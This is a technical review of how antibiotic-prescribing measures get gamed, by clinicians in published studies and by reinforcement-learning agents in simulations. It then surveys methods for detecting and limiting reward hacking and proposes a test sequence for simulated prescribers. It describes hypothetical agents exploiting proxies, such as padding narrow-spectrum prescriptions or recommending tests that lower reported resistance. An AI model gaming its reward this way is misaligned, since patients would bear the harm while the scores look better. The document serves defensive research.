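| Broad-spectrum share | Broad-spectrum prescriptions divided by all antibiotic prescriptions | Restraint with drugs that doctors want to keep in reserve | Doctors give narrow-spectrum drugs to people who need none |
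| Antibiogram resistance | Resistant samples divided by all samples tested | The chance that a drug will fail | Doctors test more patients with easily treated infections |
| Time to first dose | Share of patients with a given diagnosis who get an antibiotic within a set time | Prompt treatment of serious infection | Doctors treat before they know what is wrong |
| Cure | Patients who recover divided by patients diagnosed | Benefit to patients | Doctors diagnose more mild cases |
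| Readmission | Share of discharged patients who return within a set period, often 30 days | Lasting recovery | Patients die at home before they can return |

### Antibiotic days and broad-spectrum share

The rate of antibiotic days depends on how long patients stay as well as on what they take. Suppose ten patients each spend five days in hospital and take one antibiotic throughout. The rate is 1,000 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. If they stay two more days without antibiotics, the rate falls to 714, although nobody has taken less. A hospital can also lower its count of antibiotic days by sending patients home to finish their course, because an inpatient count stops at discharge. *A Novel Risk-Adjusted Metric to Compare Hospitals on Their Antibiotic Prescribing* also looks at total treatment time for pneumonia, adding the days after discharge to those in hospital.

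The broad-spectrum share has a similar weakness. In this invented example, a hospital starts with 1,000 prescriptions, 400 of them for broad-spectrum drugs.

| What the hospital does | Broad-spectrum | Narrow-spectrum | Broad-spectrum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Adds 200 unnecessary narrow-spectrum prescriptions | 400 | 800 | 33% |
| Moves 67 patients from broad to narrow | 333 | 667 | 33% |
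| Stops 200 unnecessary narrow-spectrum prescriptions | 400 | 400 | 50% |

Adding useless narrow-spectrum prescriptions lowers the broad-spectrum share as much as moving 67 patients to a narrower drug, and stopping those prescriptions raises it. An agent penalised for this share, but not for prescribing narrow-spectrum drugs, would have an incentive to give them to people without infections. Counting broad-spectrum prescriptions per patient seen would remove that incentive, but the reward would still need a separate penalty for unnecessary narrow-spectrum prescriptions.

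The share of prescriptions that are for broad-spectrum drugs can hide an improvement, as it did in Japan. *Significant reduction in antibiotic prescription rates in Japan* reports that the rate of oral antibiotic prescriptions had fallen by about half in 2020, five years after the country adopted a national plan. Three classes of mostly broad-spectrum drugs still made up about 70% of prescriptions, only slightly less than before. Use of those classes must therefore also have fallen by about half, but a score based on their share would have barely improved. The COVID-19 pandemic also began in 2020, so the plan may not explain the whole fall.

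### Resistance figures depend on who gets tested

An antibiogram covers only patients whose doctors sent a sample to the laboratory, which *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* describes as a substantial bias.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 urinary infections a year, of which 200 are resistant to the usual drug. In the first year, doctors test only the 200 most difficult cases, and 80 of these are resistant. In the second year, the infections are the same, but doctors also test 600 of the 800 routine cases. Resistance among routine cases is 15%, so this adds 90 resistant samples.

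| | Samples | Resistant samples | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, difficult cases only | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Second year, routine cases added | 800 | 170 | 21% |
| All infections, either year | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Reported resistance falls by almost half while the infections stay the same. The second figure is more accurate, so the extra testing is useful, but the fall does not show whether stewardship has improved. If the hospital tested only routine cases, it would report 15%, which is below the true level. Counting resistant samples instead of reporting their share would make resistance appear to rise, because the count more than doubles from 80 to 170. That count is reliable only if doctors already test nearly all resistant infections.

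Imperial College London's *Understanding antimicrobial resistance* also notes that, when hospitals are compared, low reported resistance may reflect limited testing or incomplete reporting, and a hospital that uses many antibiotics may still practise good stewardship. The article describes the AMR Burden Score, which combines resistance, prescribing and clinical outcomes. Researchers developed the score through structured rounds of expert opinion.

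A composite measure is harder to game by changing a single figure, but the testing problem remains if one of its parts comes from the antibiogram. Using the composite as a reward would also require weighting its parts, and an agent would focus on whichever part was easiest to improve relative to its weight.

### Cures, deaths and readmissions

Cure and survival rates can also be gamed, even though they concern patients directly, because both depend on which patients the hospital counts and when. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with severe sepsis die, a death rate of 20%. The hospital then looks harder for sepsis and finds 500 more patients with milder cases, 25 of whom die. The death rate falls to 15%, even if every patient has the same outcome as before. Additional mild infections can raise the cure rate on the simulated ward in the same way.

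The place of death made a similar difference in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021). Among patients with suspected sepsis at 114 US hospitals, deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2% after a new national sepsis measure took effect, while discharges to hospice, which cares for people near the end of life, rose from 6.3% to 7.2%. The combined rate barely changed, from 20.3% to 20.4%. An agent rewarded for each patient who left hospital alive would have received more reward because of this shift.

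Deaths after discharge can lower readmission rates. If 20 of 100 discharged patients become seriously ill at home and all return, the rate is 20%. If five of them die before they can return, it is 15%. A reward based on readmission may also work against stewardship, because longer or broader treatment might prevent a few relapses while increasing resistance. The measure may soon matter more for infections. *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis* (Anishchenko and Murphy, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, proposed adding sepsis to its programme for reducing readmissions.

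### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

In 2004, US hospitals began publicly reporting the share of pneumonia patients who received an antibiotic within four hours of arrival, and some insurers tied payments to this measure. The score covered only patients who left the hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis, so someone given antibiotics for a cough who turned out to have heart failure didn't count. Immediately giving antibiotics to everyone with possible pneumonia symptoms could therefore raise the score but never lower it.

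*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared 518 patients admitted to one hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first half of 2003, before the four-hour target, or the first half of 2005, after it. The share treated within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%. But the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%, and the average number of antibiotics per patient rose from 1.39 to 1.66. Mortality did not change significantly. The published percentages imply that confirmed cases rose from about 151 to 188, while unconfirmed ones rose from about 48 to 131. A busier season might explain the rise in confirmed cases but is unlikely to explain the rise in unconfirmed ones. The study had no comparison hospital, so other causes remain possible.

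At a second hospital, diagnosis became less accurate without much gain in speed. Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients before and after the target for giving the first antibiotic dose changed from eight hours to four. Under the four-hour target, the odds that a patient met standard criteria for pneumonia at admission were 39% lower. The average time to the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158, probably because most patients were already getting antibiotics within four hours and there was little room to improve.

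National data gave a different result. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither increase was statistically significant. Hospitals with higher timing scores mainly had shorter waits for all patients, which is a real improvement in care.

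The single-hospital studies covered patients already admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis, while the national study covered everyone with respiratory symptoms. If false diagnoses had tripled across the country, as they did in the first hospital, the national study should have found a clear rise in pneumonia diagnoses. It didn't, which is strong evidence against widespread gaming. But the study couldn't determine whether each diagnosis was correct or which hospitals had money at stake. It cites an earlier study of hospitals that did face financial incentives, which found that those with better timing scores gave more antibiotics for conditions such as heart failure and asthma.

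The organisations behind the measure later extended the limit to six hours and excluded cases of "diagnostic uncertainty". Hospitals could exploit this exclusion by recording doubt about patients they had treated late. In *Time to Antibiotics for Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Daas, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) returned to the hospital that Kanwar and colleagues had studied. In 2008, under the six-hour rule, 90.6% of patients were treated in time. The final diagnosis matched the admitting one in only 64.3%, compared with 75.5% in 2003, so relaxing the target had not undone the change in diagnosis. Misdiagnosis is also common without a four-hour rule. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 17,000 patients in 48 Michigan hospitals in which 12% of pneumonia diagnoses were inappropriate, and almost 90% of those patients got a full course of antibiotics.

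### SEP-1 and antibiotics for sepsis

CMS introduced the sepsis measure SEP-1 in October 2015. Within three hours of recognising severe sepsis, staff must measure lactate (a sign of poor circulation), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics, plus fluids for some patients. Further steps follow within six hours. A hospital gets no credit for a patient if staff miss any required step, so once they miss one, completing the rest can't improve the score, even if it helps the patient.

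Rhee and colleagues studied 117,510 patients between 2013 and 2017. They identified suspected sepsis from test results and vital signs instead of diagnosis codes, so that a growing tendency to diagnose sepsis would not distort the comparison. Lactate testing increased when SEP-1 began. The share of patients given broad-spectrum antibiotics active against *Pseudomonas* rose from 27.7% to 40.4% over the four years, but the rise began before SEP-1 and did not speed up afterwards. The combined rate of death and discharge to hospice did not improve.

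*The Impact of Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services SEP-1 Core Measure* (Anderson, Moehring and colleagues, 2022) covered 701,055 admissions at 26 hospitals. Over two years, antibiotic days per 1,000 patient-days rose by 24.4%, sepsis diagnoses increased, and deaths per 1,000 patients fell by 38.5%. Hospitals were already preparing for SEP-1 in the first of those years, so the study can't show how fast antibiotic use was rising before they began to prepare. It is also hard to credit such a large fall in deaths to one sepsis measure without a comparison group.

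A third study's findings fall between those of the other two. *Treatment of Sepsis with New Program Deemed Success* (Lutz, 2020) reports that antibiotic use increased in only one of the four categories the researchers examined. Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether SEP-1 increased broad-spectrum use beyond the existing trend.

The potential for overuse is large. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* covered 241 US hospitals from 2017 to 2021 and found resistant organisms in only 9.5% of suspected sepsis cases treated with broad-spectrum drugs. Doctors can't tell in advance which patients have resistant infections, so the other prescriptions weren't necessarily mistakes. But a reward for prompt broad-spectrum treatment would give an agent no reason to try to distinguish these patients from the rest.

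These studies cover years when hospitals only had to report their SEP-1 results. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) describes CMS's plan to tie payment to performance and the objections of six professional societies, partly over broad-spectrum antibiotic use. By May 2026, Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) was offering guidance on the measure to hospitals in the payment programme too. Linking payment to performance could have larger effects, good or bad, than these studies show.

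Some schemes also score restraint. HMS's *2026 Performance Index Cheat Sheet* (2026), for Michigan hospitals, includes measures for prompt antibiotics in certain sepsis cases and appropriate treatment length for uncomplicated pneumonia, so a hospital can't earn full marks by starting antibiotics quickly but continuing them too long. But the two measures cover different patients, so neither discourages an unnecessary first dose for someone with suspected sepsis.

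### Diagnosis codes that justify a prescription

Many outpatient measures count antibiotics only for diagnoses that never need them, such as an ordinary cold. A clinician can improve the score by prescribing less or by recording a different diagnosis, which researchers call diagnostic shifting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with colds get antibiotics, a rate of 10%. If clinicians record 30 of those 100 as having sinusitis, the rate falls to 7.2% (70 of 970), even though every patient gets the same treatment.

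*Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (Percival, Dukes and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in data on 445,349 visits to seven walk-in clinics in Iowa from 2018 to 2023. Clinicians received regular reports comparing their prescribing for such "never-event" diagnoses with that of their peers. The measure excluded any visit with a diagnosis code that might justify an antibiotic.

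| | Before the reports | After they began |
|---|---|---|
| Never-event visits with an antibiotic | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Visits coded as never-events | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| All visits with an antibiotic | 23.1% | 23.7% |

The measure improved while prescribing as a whole rose slightly. In interviews, some clinicians admitted to changing their codes, and one said, "I've only changed how I play the computer game." The published counts imply that never-event visits accounted for only about 5% of antibiotics prescribed before the reports began, so even a perfect score would have left most prescribing unchanged.

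Gaming probably doesn't explain all of the change. After adjusting for the pandemic, season and patients' characteristics, Percival and colleagues found that overall prescribing fell by 8% when the reports began, then rose by about 1% a month. At that rate, the reduction would have disappeared in eight or nine months. Some clinicians said they had learned to code more accurately, so part of the shift may have been a correction. The study had no comparison clinics and can't separate these effects.

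Diagnosis codes can also change for reasons unrelated to a measure. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that recorded cases of streptococcal throat infection, which justifies antibiotics, rose from 1 during a feedback programme to 591 after it ended. The researchers thought it unlikely that clinicians were shifting diagnoses, because they were no longer receiving feedback. *A pilot intervention to improve the management of urinary tract infections* describes a project at US veterans' clinics in which researchers expected clinicians to switch codes to meet an 80% target but found no evidence that they did.

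One remedy is to count all respiratory diagnoses together. *Implementing with intention* (Castillo, Frost and colleagues, 2025) describes one such measure, AXR, the share of respiratory illnesses that lead to an antibiotic within three days. Recording a cold as sinusitis doesn't improve the score, because both diagnoses count. But AXR doesn't measure the choice of drug, the dose or the length of treatment, and it falls during a viral outbreak even if doctors change nothing. It also excludes patients who have another condition that needs an antibiotic, so a clinician could still remove a visit from the measure by adding a diagnosis such as a skin infection.

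A broad measure of this kind can accompany a real reduction in prescribing. *Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network* reports that antibiotic prescribing for respiratory conditions in a Utah network fell from 48% to 33%. According to Live Science's *What the US could learn from Japan's incentive for responsible antibiotic use*, clinicians could earn extra pay for meeting a prescribing target, but the network also educated clinicians and patients and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The effect of the extra pay alone is unknown.

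### Japan's payment for not prescribing

In April 2018, Japan began paying children's clinics for not prescribing antibiotics. The payment was 800 yen per case, then about $7.30, for early-stage respiratory and gastrointestinal infections, according to *The consequence of financial incentives for not prescribing antibiotics* (2022). To claim it, doctors must explain to the child's caregivers why they are not prescribing an antibiotic, Live Science reports.

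CIDRAP's *Japan financial incentives helped reduce antibiotic prescriptions* describes a study of 165,113 children that compared those whose care fell under the incentive policy with similar children whose care did not. Within the first month, antibiotic prescriptions fell by 44.9% relative to the comparison group. Doctors could hardly have learned to diagnose better in a month, so they probably already knew that many of these prescriptions were unnecessary.

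A payment for each untreated case could tempt clinics to see more children with colds, or to withhold antibiotics from children who need them. The evidence on both risks is fairly reassuring. *Impact of antimicrobial stewardship fee on prescribing for Japanese pediatric patients* found no marked change in how often children visited clinics. Prescribing also fell at clinics that did not claim the fee, which suggests that national awareness campaigns contributed.

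Yamamoto, Goto and Ikenoue, in *Impact of National Policies Promoting Appropriate Antibiotic Use on Outpatient Prescriptions*, looked for harm from undertreatment and found no overall increase in hospital stays for bacterial complications. Stays did increase among those aged 6 to 18 after the second policy they examined. The fee is unlikely to be the direct cause because it covered younger children, up to age three at first and up to six from April 2020. Still, the increase is a reason to keep measuring complications alongside prescriptions.

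### What carries over to a trained agent

An agent can game a measure in the same way as a doctor, for example by writing unnecessary narrow-spectrum prescriptions to lower the broad-spectrum share. But doctors have reasons to hold back, because they care about their patients, worry about their reputations and have little time to study a scoring formula, while an agent's training pushes it only towards a higher reward. The studies that found no gaming among doctors therefore offer little reassurance about an agent trained on the same measure.

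An agent can exploit a loophole only if it controls the action the loophole requires. In the ward simulator, the number of prescriptions is fixed, so the agent can't lower the broad-spectrum share by adding narrow-spectrum prescriptions. In the community simulator, the agent can treat people without infections, so it could lower the share this way if a designer added that share to the reward. Neither agent can change a diagnosis code, discharge a patient early or send someone to hospice.

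Gaming by people can still affect an agent through its training data. At the hospital that Kanwar and colleagues studied, about 41% of patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in 2005 turned out to have something else. An agent trained on such records and rewarded for treating everyone with that admitting diagnosis would learn to repeat the overtreatment. An agent trained on the Iowa clinics' records might likewise learn that sinusitis needs antibiotics more often than it does, because some patients recorded as having sinusitis may have had colds.

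An agent's control over testing would matter most if its reward included resistance. In Lee and Blumberg's simulator, the community part of the reward uses observed resistance, but the simulator generates the readings and the agent cannot choose whom to test. The agent can lower the readings only by changing resistance itself or by timing its prescriptions around the updates.

A deployed system might also recommend which patients need a laboratory sample. In the urinary infection example, adding routine samples lowered reported resistance by about 19 percentage points. With λ at 0.5 and resistance written as a fraction, as before, that change would raise the reward as much as 19 additional cures per 100 patients. A system could therefore raise its score by recommending individually reasonable tests, without falsifying data or changing a prescription. This is conjecture, since no agent has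 been reported to do it.

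## Finding and limiting reward gaming before a policy is used

Researchers need a separate measure of the goal to tell whether an agent has gamed its reward, and hospitals rarely have one. In a simulation, however, researchers can choose one reward as the true goal, train an agent on a different one and score the agent on both. They have done this for insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions.

### Two medical tasks with a known goal

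*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) built both tasks on existing simulators. In the glucose task, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the pandemic task, modelled on Austin, Texas, the agent receives daily test results and can raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions, which has five settings.

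For glucose control, Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true goal, from the view of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. Agents with larger neural networks lowered the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even though each avoided emergency visit saved $1,350. Later studies swapped the two rewards, so the proxy in the version by Laidlaw and colleagues prioritizes low cost and the true reward measures the patient's health. Their pandemic proxy includes infections and the burden of restrictions but omits the political cost. The table gives the true reward, which for trained agents is the median of five training runs.

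| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In both tasks, the agent trained on the proxy performed much worse than the base policy, which meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. In the glucose task, the patient's total health penalty was more than eight times as large as under the base policy.

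Whether the pandemic lockdowns were needless depends partly on what counts as needless. In Pan and colleagues' runs, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also counts the political cost of restricting people when few are visibly ill. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a policy that was trained on the same kind of proxy and keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. The proxy omits political cost, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports has a weight of 10 in the true reward. This is the same as the weight on infections and 100 times the weight on the level of restrictions, although the terms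 may be on different scales.

In Pan and colleagues' pandemic task, leaving out a reward term did more damage than giving one the wrong weight. When they kept every term but gave too little weight to health, the true reward did not drop. A wrong weight did cause gaming in one of their traffic tasks, so this is not a general rule. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for agents that gamed the proxy. A good correlation between the two in hospital data is therefore only weak evidence that a policy won't game an antibiotic reward.

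No antibiotic simulation study appears to have made the same comparison. Lee and Liu report cures and resistance alongside the reward, but the resistant fraction is part of that reward. The community simulator would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could define the true reward as the outcomes of all patients over several simulated years, then train one agent on it and a second on a proxy, such as low reported resistance plus a low broad-spectrum share. They could then score both agents, and a policy that imitates current prescribing, on the true reward. If the second agent did worse than current prescribing, it would have gamed the proxy. If it scored between current prescribing and the first agent, the proxy would be flawed but still useful.

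When nobody can measure the true goal, researchers can look for agents that behave very differently from a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tried three such detectors on 13 pandemic policies, six of which they had judged problematic. One detector gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 88% of the time. Another did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The detector that scored 88% reached only 57% on a traffic task, so a designer could not know in advance which detector to trust. The automated detectors of Shihab and colleagues appear more accurate. On episodes that experts had labelled, they caught 81.7% of the gaming, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. But two of the six detectors need a separate measurement of the true objective, and none of the tasks was medical.

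### Shaping a reward without changing its best policy

Designers add shaping terms because final outcomes arrive too late to teach an agent much. One form of shaping is provably safe in a limited sense. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number that says how good each state is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the state changes from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over the first two steps, the agent receives

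[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The middle state cancels, and so does every later state except the last. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so if the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every episode, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and the best policy stays the same.

An agent that earns a fixed 1-point bonus each time an ill patient gets well can earn it again by letting the patient relapse and treating the new episode, because the relapse does not cancel the bonus. If the bonus instead comes from a potential of 1 for "well" and 0 for "ill", the agent gains γ for the recovery and loses 1 for a relapse on the next step. Discounting reduces that loss to γ, so the cycle earns nothing. On the simulated ward, the bonus for the broad-spectrum drug repeats daily whatever happens to the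 patient. Replacing it with a potential that rises as the bacterial load falls would give equally early feedback. The agent might then use the drug much less, which would show whether the reward's other terms justify using it.

This kind of shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If the reward omits untreated infections, the best policy still doesn't account for them after shaping.

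*medR* examined intermediate rewards using records of sepsis treatment, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. Some reward functions simply added bonuses for stable measurements to a reward for survival. They tracked survival well but scored poorly on a measure of how much patients improved for the amount of treatment received. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which the agent collects stability bonuses by keeping a patient safe without improving their condition. No agent treated a patient, so this explanation is inferred from scores on past records and estimated policy values.

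The paper's own reward uses the change in a potential, minus a penalty for treatment. Without the potential, the correlation between the reward and a score based on survival and stable organ function fell from 0.68 to 0.44 for sepsis and from 0.69 to 0.41 for ventilation, but only from 0.60 to 0.54 for dialysis. The estimated values of the dialysis policies were −34.7 for *medR*'s better version and −35.6 for the simple mixture, but the uncertainty intervals were more than 30 points wide, so these values do not separate the two approaches either.

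Because *medR* has no separate reward for the final outcome, the guarantee about the best policy does not apply. The intermediate potentials still cancel, so the agent's total over a whole record depends only on the patient's measured condition at the start and the end, and on how much treatment it gave. The agent earns the same total for two patients who start and end in the same condition after the same time and treatment, even if one spent days in organ failure. The potential also shrinks over time to discourage long stays, so a recovery counts for less the later the record ends.

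### Limits instead of penalties, and curves instead of one weight

Zhao argues that designers should not express absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because other rewards can outweigh the penalty. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, it is safer to remove penicillin from the list of actions, so that the agent cannot choose it for any reward.

For quantities like resistance, a designer can instead set a cap and ask for the greatest benefit within it. In the invented one-drug town, where resistance settles at the share of patients treated, the best policy treats 25%. Capping resistance at 20% lowers net successes from 875 to 840 per 10,000 patients. A resistance weight λ of about 0.12 (a relative weight λ/(1 − λ) of 0.14) would produce the same policy, but a hospital committee can debate a 20% cap much more easily. If only 35% of patients had an infection instead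 of 70%, the agent with the fixed weight would cut treatment to 15%, while the capped agent would stay at 20%, because going below the cap earns no extra reward.

Caps on averages can still permit rare disasters, so Zhao also wants limits on individual actions and authority for clinicians to intervene. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints, like rewards, have to be specified correctly. Singha adds that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still game a flawed reward. For example, an agent with a cap on its share of broad-spectrum prescriptions could comply by adding unnecessary narrow-spectrum ones.

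When people disagree about the right trade-off, Zhao recommends reporting the whole curve of best available combinations, known as a Pareto frontier. In the town, lowering resistance from 25% to 21% means 22 fewer net successes per 10,000 patients, or about 5.5 for each percentage point. Lowering it from 16.1% to 9.7% means 216 fewer, or about 34 per point. A reader who sees only the policy for one weight cannot tell which of these rates applies.

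On the simulated ward, the policy with the heaviest resistance penalty did worse on both resistance and cures than two other policies, so it does not belong on the frontier. A frontier also cannot show harms that none of its axes measure. *medR* uses a frontier to compare candidate rewards on three scores, then picks the one nearest to an ideal point. This rule still decides how to trade the scores against each other, but it does so with a distance formula instead of clinical judgment.

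### Staying close to a trusted policy

A proxy usually works tolerably well in ordinary situations and breaks down in unusual ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the agent strays from a base policy. They prove that, for a proxy with correlation r to the true reward under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where they measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. The quantity χ² compares how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action, and it is zero if they behave identically. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.5. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.25. If χ² is 1, the bound falls to −0.125 and no longer rules out harm.

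The effect of penalising an agent for departing from the base policy depends heavily on which differences are penalised. Language-model training commonly penalises differences in the choice of action. In the glucose task, this left the true reward at −73.4 or −74.8 thousand, depending on the distance measure, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6 thousand. Giving a little less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over days it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised differences in the situations reached, the true reward rose to −47.6 thousand, achieving 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, their best version achieved only 21% of the available gain.

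An antibiotic agent could make the insulin mistake by prescribing slightly more often than doctors do. Each decision would look normal, but the pressure on the drug would settle at a higher level. On the steep part of the community simulator's resistance curve, a small rise in pressure causes a large rise in resistance.

The method has two practical weaknesses for antibiotic prescribing. First, Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a hospital could not choose the strength this way because it cannot observe the true reward. Second, if the trusted policy is current prescribing, it includes the overuse that stewardship is meant to reduce. If doctors almost always treat a certain group, withholding antibiotics from that group counts as a large departure even when it would be harmless.

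### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. A second version of the method assumes that the designer knows which features matter, such as infections and the level of restrictions, but not their weights. It also identifies the weights under which the policy would do worst, which shows the designer where the proxy is weak.

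Both versions had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward contained a feature that was missing during training. In prescribing, this version would therefore protect better against giving resistance the wrong weight than against leaving untreated infections out of the reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation. They searched for the value with the best worst-case result and chose 0.7 for the pandemic task and 0.9 for the glucose task. If the family is too broad, the agent may become too cautious.

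The way the designer expresses the rewards can also determine which policy worst-case training produces. Suppose each prescription in the one-drug town does additional harm outside it, equal to between 0.1 and 0.4 of a cure. Every policy scores lowest when the harm is 0.4, so worst-case training treats only 11% of patients. If the designer instead scores each policy by its gain over short-sighted prescribing, which treats 50%, any policy that treats fewer people gains least when the harm is 0.1. That becomes the worst case, and the agent treats 21%. Liu and colleagues avoid arbitrary units by giving all rewards the same average and spread under the reference policy. For antibiotics, the choice of reference policy would then need as much scrutiny as the weight given to resistance.

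### Repairing a reward from feedback

Designers usually correct a bad reward by hand after seeing what the agent does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process:

1. Train an agent on the proxy.
2. Show a judge pairs of complete runs, one by the agent and one by a reference policy, and record which run the judge prefers.
3. Learn a correction to the proxy that agrees with these preferences, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour in rejected runs.
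4. Train the agent again on the corrected reward and repeat.

In all four of their tasks, including glucose and the pandemic, the repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy. With nine runs per method, the repair method significantly beat every alternative at some stage in every task except traffic. A reference policy with random settings worked about as well as a sensible one, because the method needs a contrast more than a good example. However, when the researchers trained new glucose agents for much longer on the repaired reward, performance eventually deteriorated.

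In these experiments, a formula rather than people generated the preferences. It used the true reward, with some random error, so the feedback contained information about everything that mattered. A glucose run covers 20 simulated days (5,760 steps), but clinicians repairing an antibiotic reward might have to compare years of prescribing in two simulated communities, and they could object only to harms they could see.

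Wide disagreement among value estimates or human ratings can be a warning of reward gaming. Singha's method lowers the reward where they disagree, and it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% on simple grid tasks with simulated raters. But raters who all consider only the patient being treated may agree closely and still overlook later patients.

### A test sequence for an antibiotic reward

The following tests apply these results to a simulated prescriber. No published antibiotic study appears to have used the whole sequence. Choosing the thresholds requires judgment, and researchers should set them before training.

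1. Compare the sizes of the terms. Calculate the most that one prescription can add to or subtract from each term over all the days it affects. Then write out pairs of patient histories that clinicians can rank without argument, such as a quick cure with a narrow-spectrum drug and a month of useless broad-spectrum treatment, and total the reward for each. The reward fails if it ranks any pair wrongly, or if a bonus for choosing a drug can outweigh what the drug does.

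2. Vary the weights. Halve and double each one, train again, and score every policy under every version of the reward. If treatment of a whole group of patients switches on or off within the range of weights that clinicians find reasonable, the specification has failed. If an agent earns less under its own reward than an agent trained on different weights, training has failed, and the researchers must fix that before they can judge the reward.

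3. Train several seeds, perhaps 20. A claimed improvement fails if it is no larger than the differences between runs. Then repeat with longer training and larger networks. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops in true reward as networks grew, and the pandemic policy they trusted had two layers of only 16 units. Lee and Liu's network is also very small. Better information needs the same check, because more testing in the pandemic task slightly lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. The reward fails if larger or better-informed agents score higher while patients do worse.

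4. Score the agent on outcomes absent from the reward. Depending on the reward, these might include infected patients left untreated, days of illness, the number of resistant bacteria, and results for the group that fares worst. The reward fails if the agent earns more than an imitation of current prescribing but does worse on any of these outcomes by more than the agreed margin.

5. Add the option to withhold, along with self-clearing infections and harm from unnecessary drugs if the simulator lacks them. Try the agent on two extreme populations, one in which nobody is infected and one in which everybody has a severe, treatable infection, and let its observations reflect this. It fails if it keeps prescribing in the first or often withholds in the second.

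6. Swap the resistance model. Run the same policy, without further training, where resistance fades more slowly or never, where patients infect each other, and where bacteria can resist one drug but not another. The policy fails if it does worse than current prescribing in any version that microbiologists consider plausible. Training a new agent in the failed version helps to locate the fault. If the new agent does well on the outcomes in test 4, the reward may be sound and the old policy too dependent on one simulator.

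7. Compare the agent with simple rules. Give the rules the same information and tune them on the same simulator. Candidates include one drug for everyone, a fixed threshold for infection probability, and always using the drug with the least resistance. The agent fails if the best rule does as well, allowing for differences between runs, as giving everyone nitrofurantoin nearly did in the Boston urinary infection data.

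### Evidence needed before clinical use

The seven tests show only how an agent behaves in simulation. In a narrative review, Zhao proposes a six-rung ladder of evidence for reinforcement learning in healthcare, though it is not a regulatory standard.

| Rung | Question | What it would require for antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Clinicians and patients review the actions, the reward and whose harm it counts |
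| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Enough similar patients received each option, including no drug |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several estimation methods agree, and the policy beats simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes? | Tests 2 to 6, plus other hospitals and later years |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real work? | Silent use, then limited advice to doctors, then a controlled trial |
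| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, with a plan for withdrawing the system |

The simulated prescribers provide evidence on how to formulate the problem and some evidence on stress testing. Studies based on hospital records go as far as estimating how a policy would perform, but they often have few cases to support those estimates for treatments that doctors rarely chose.

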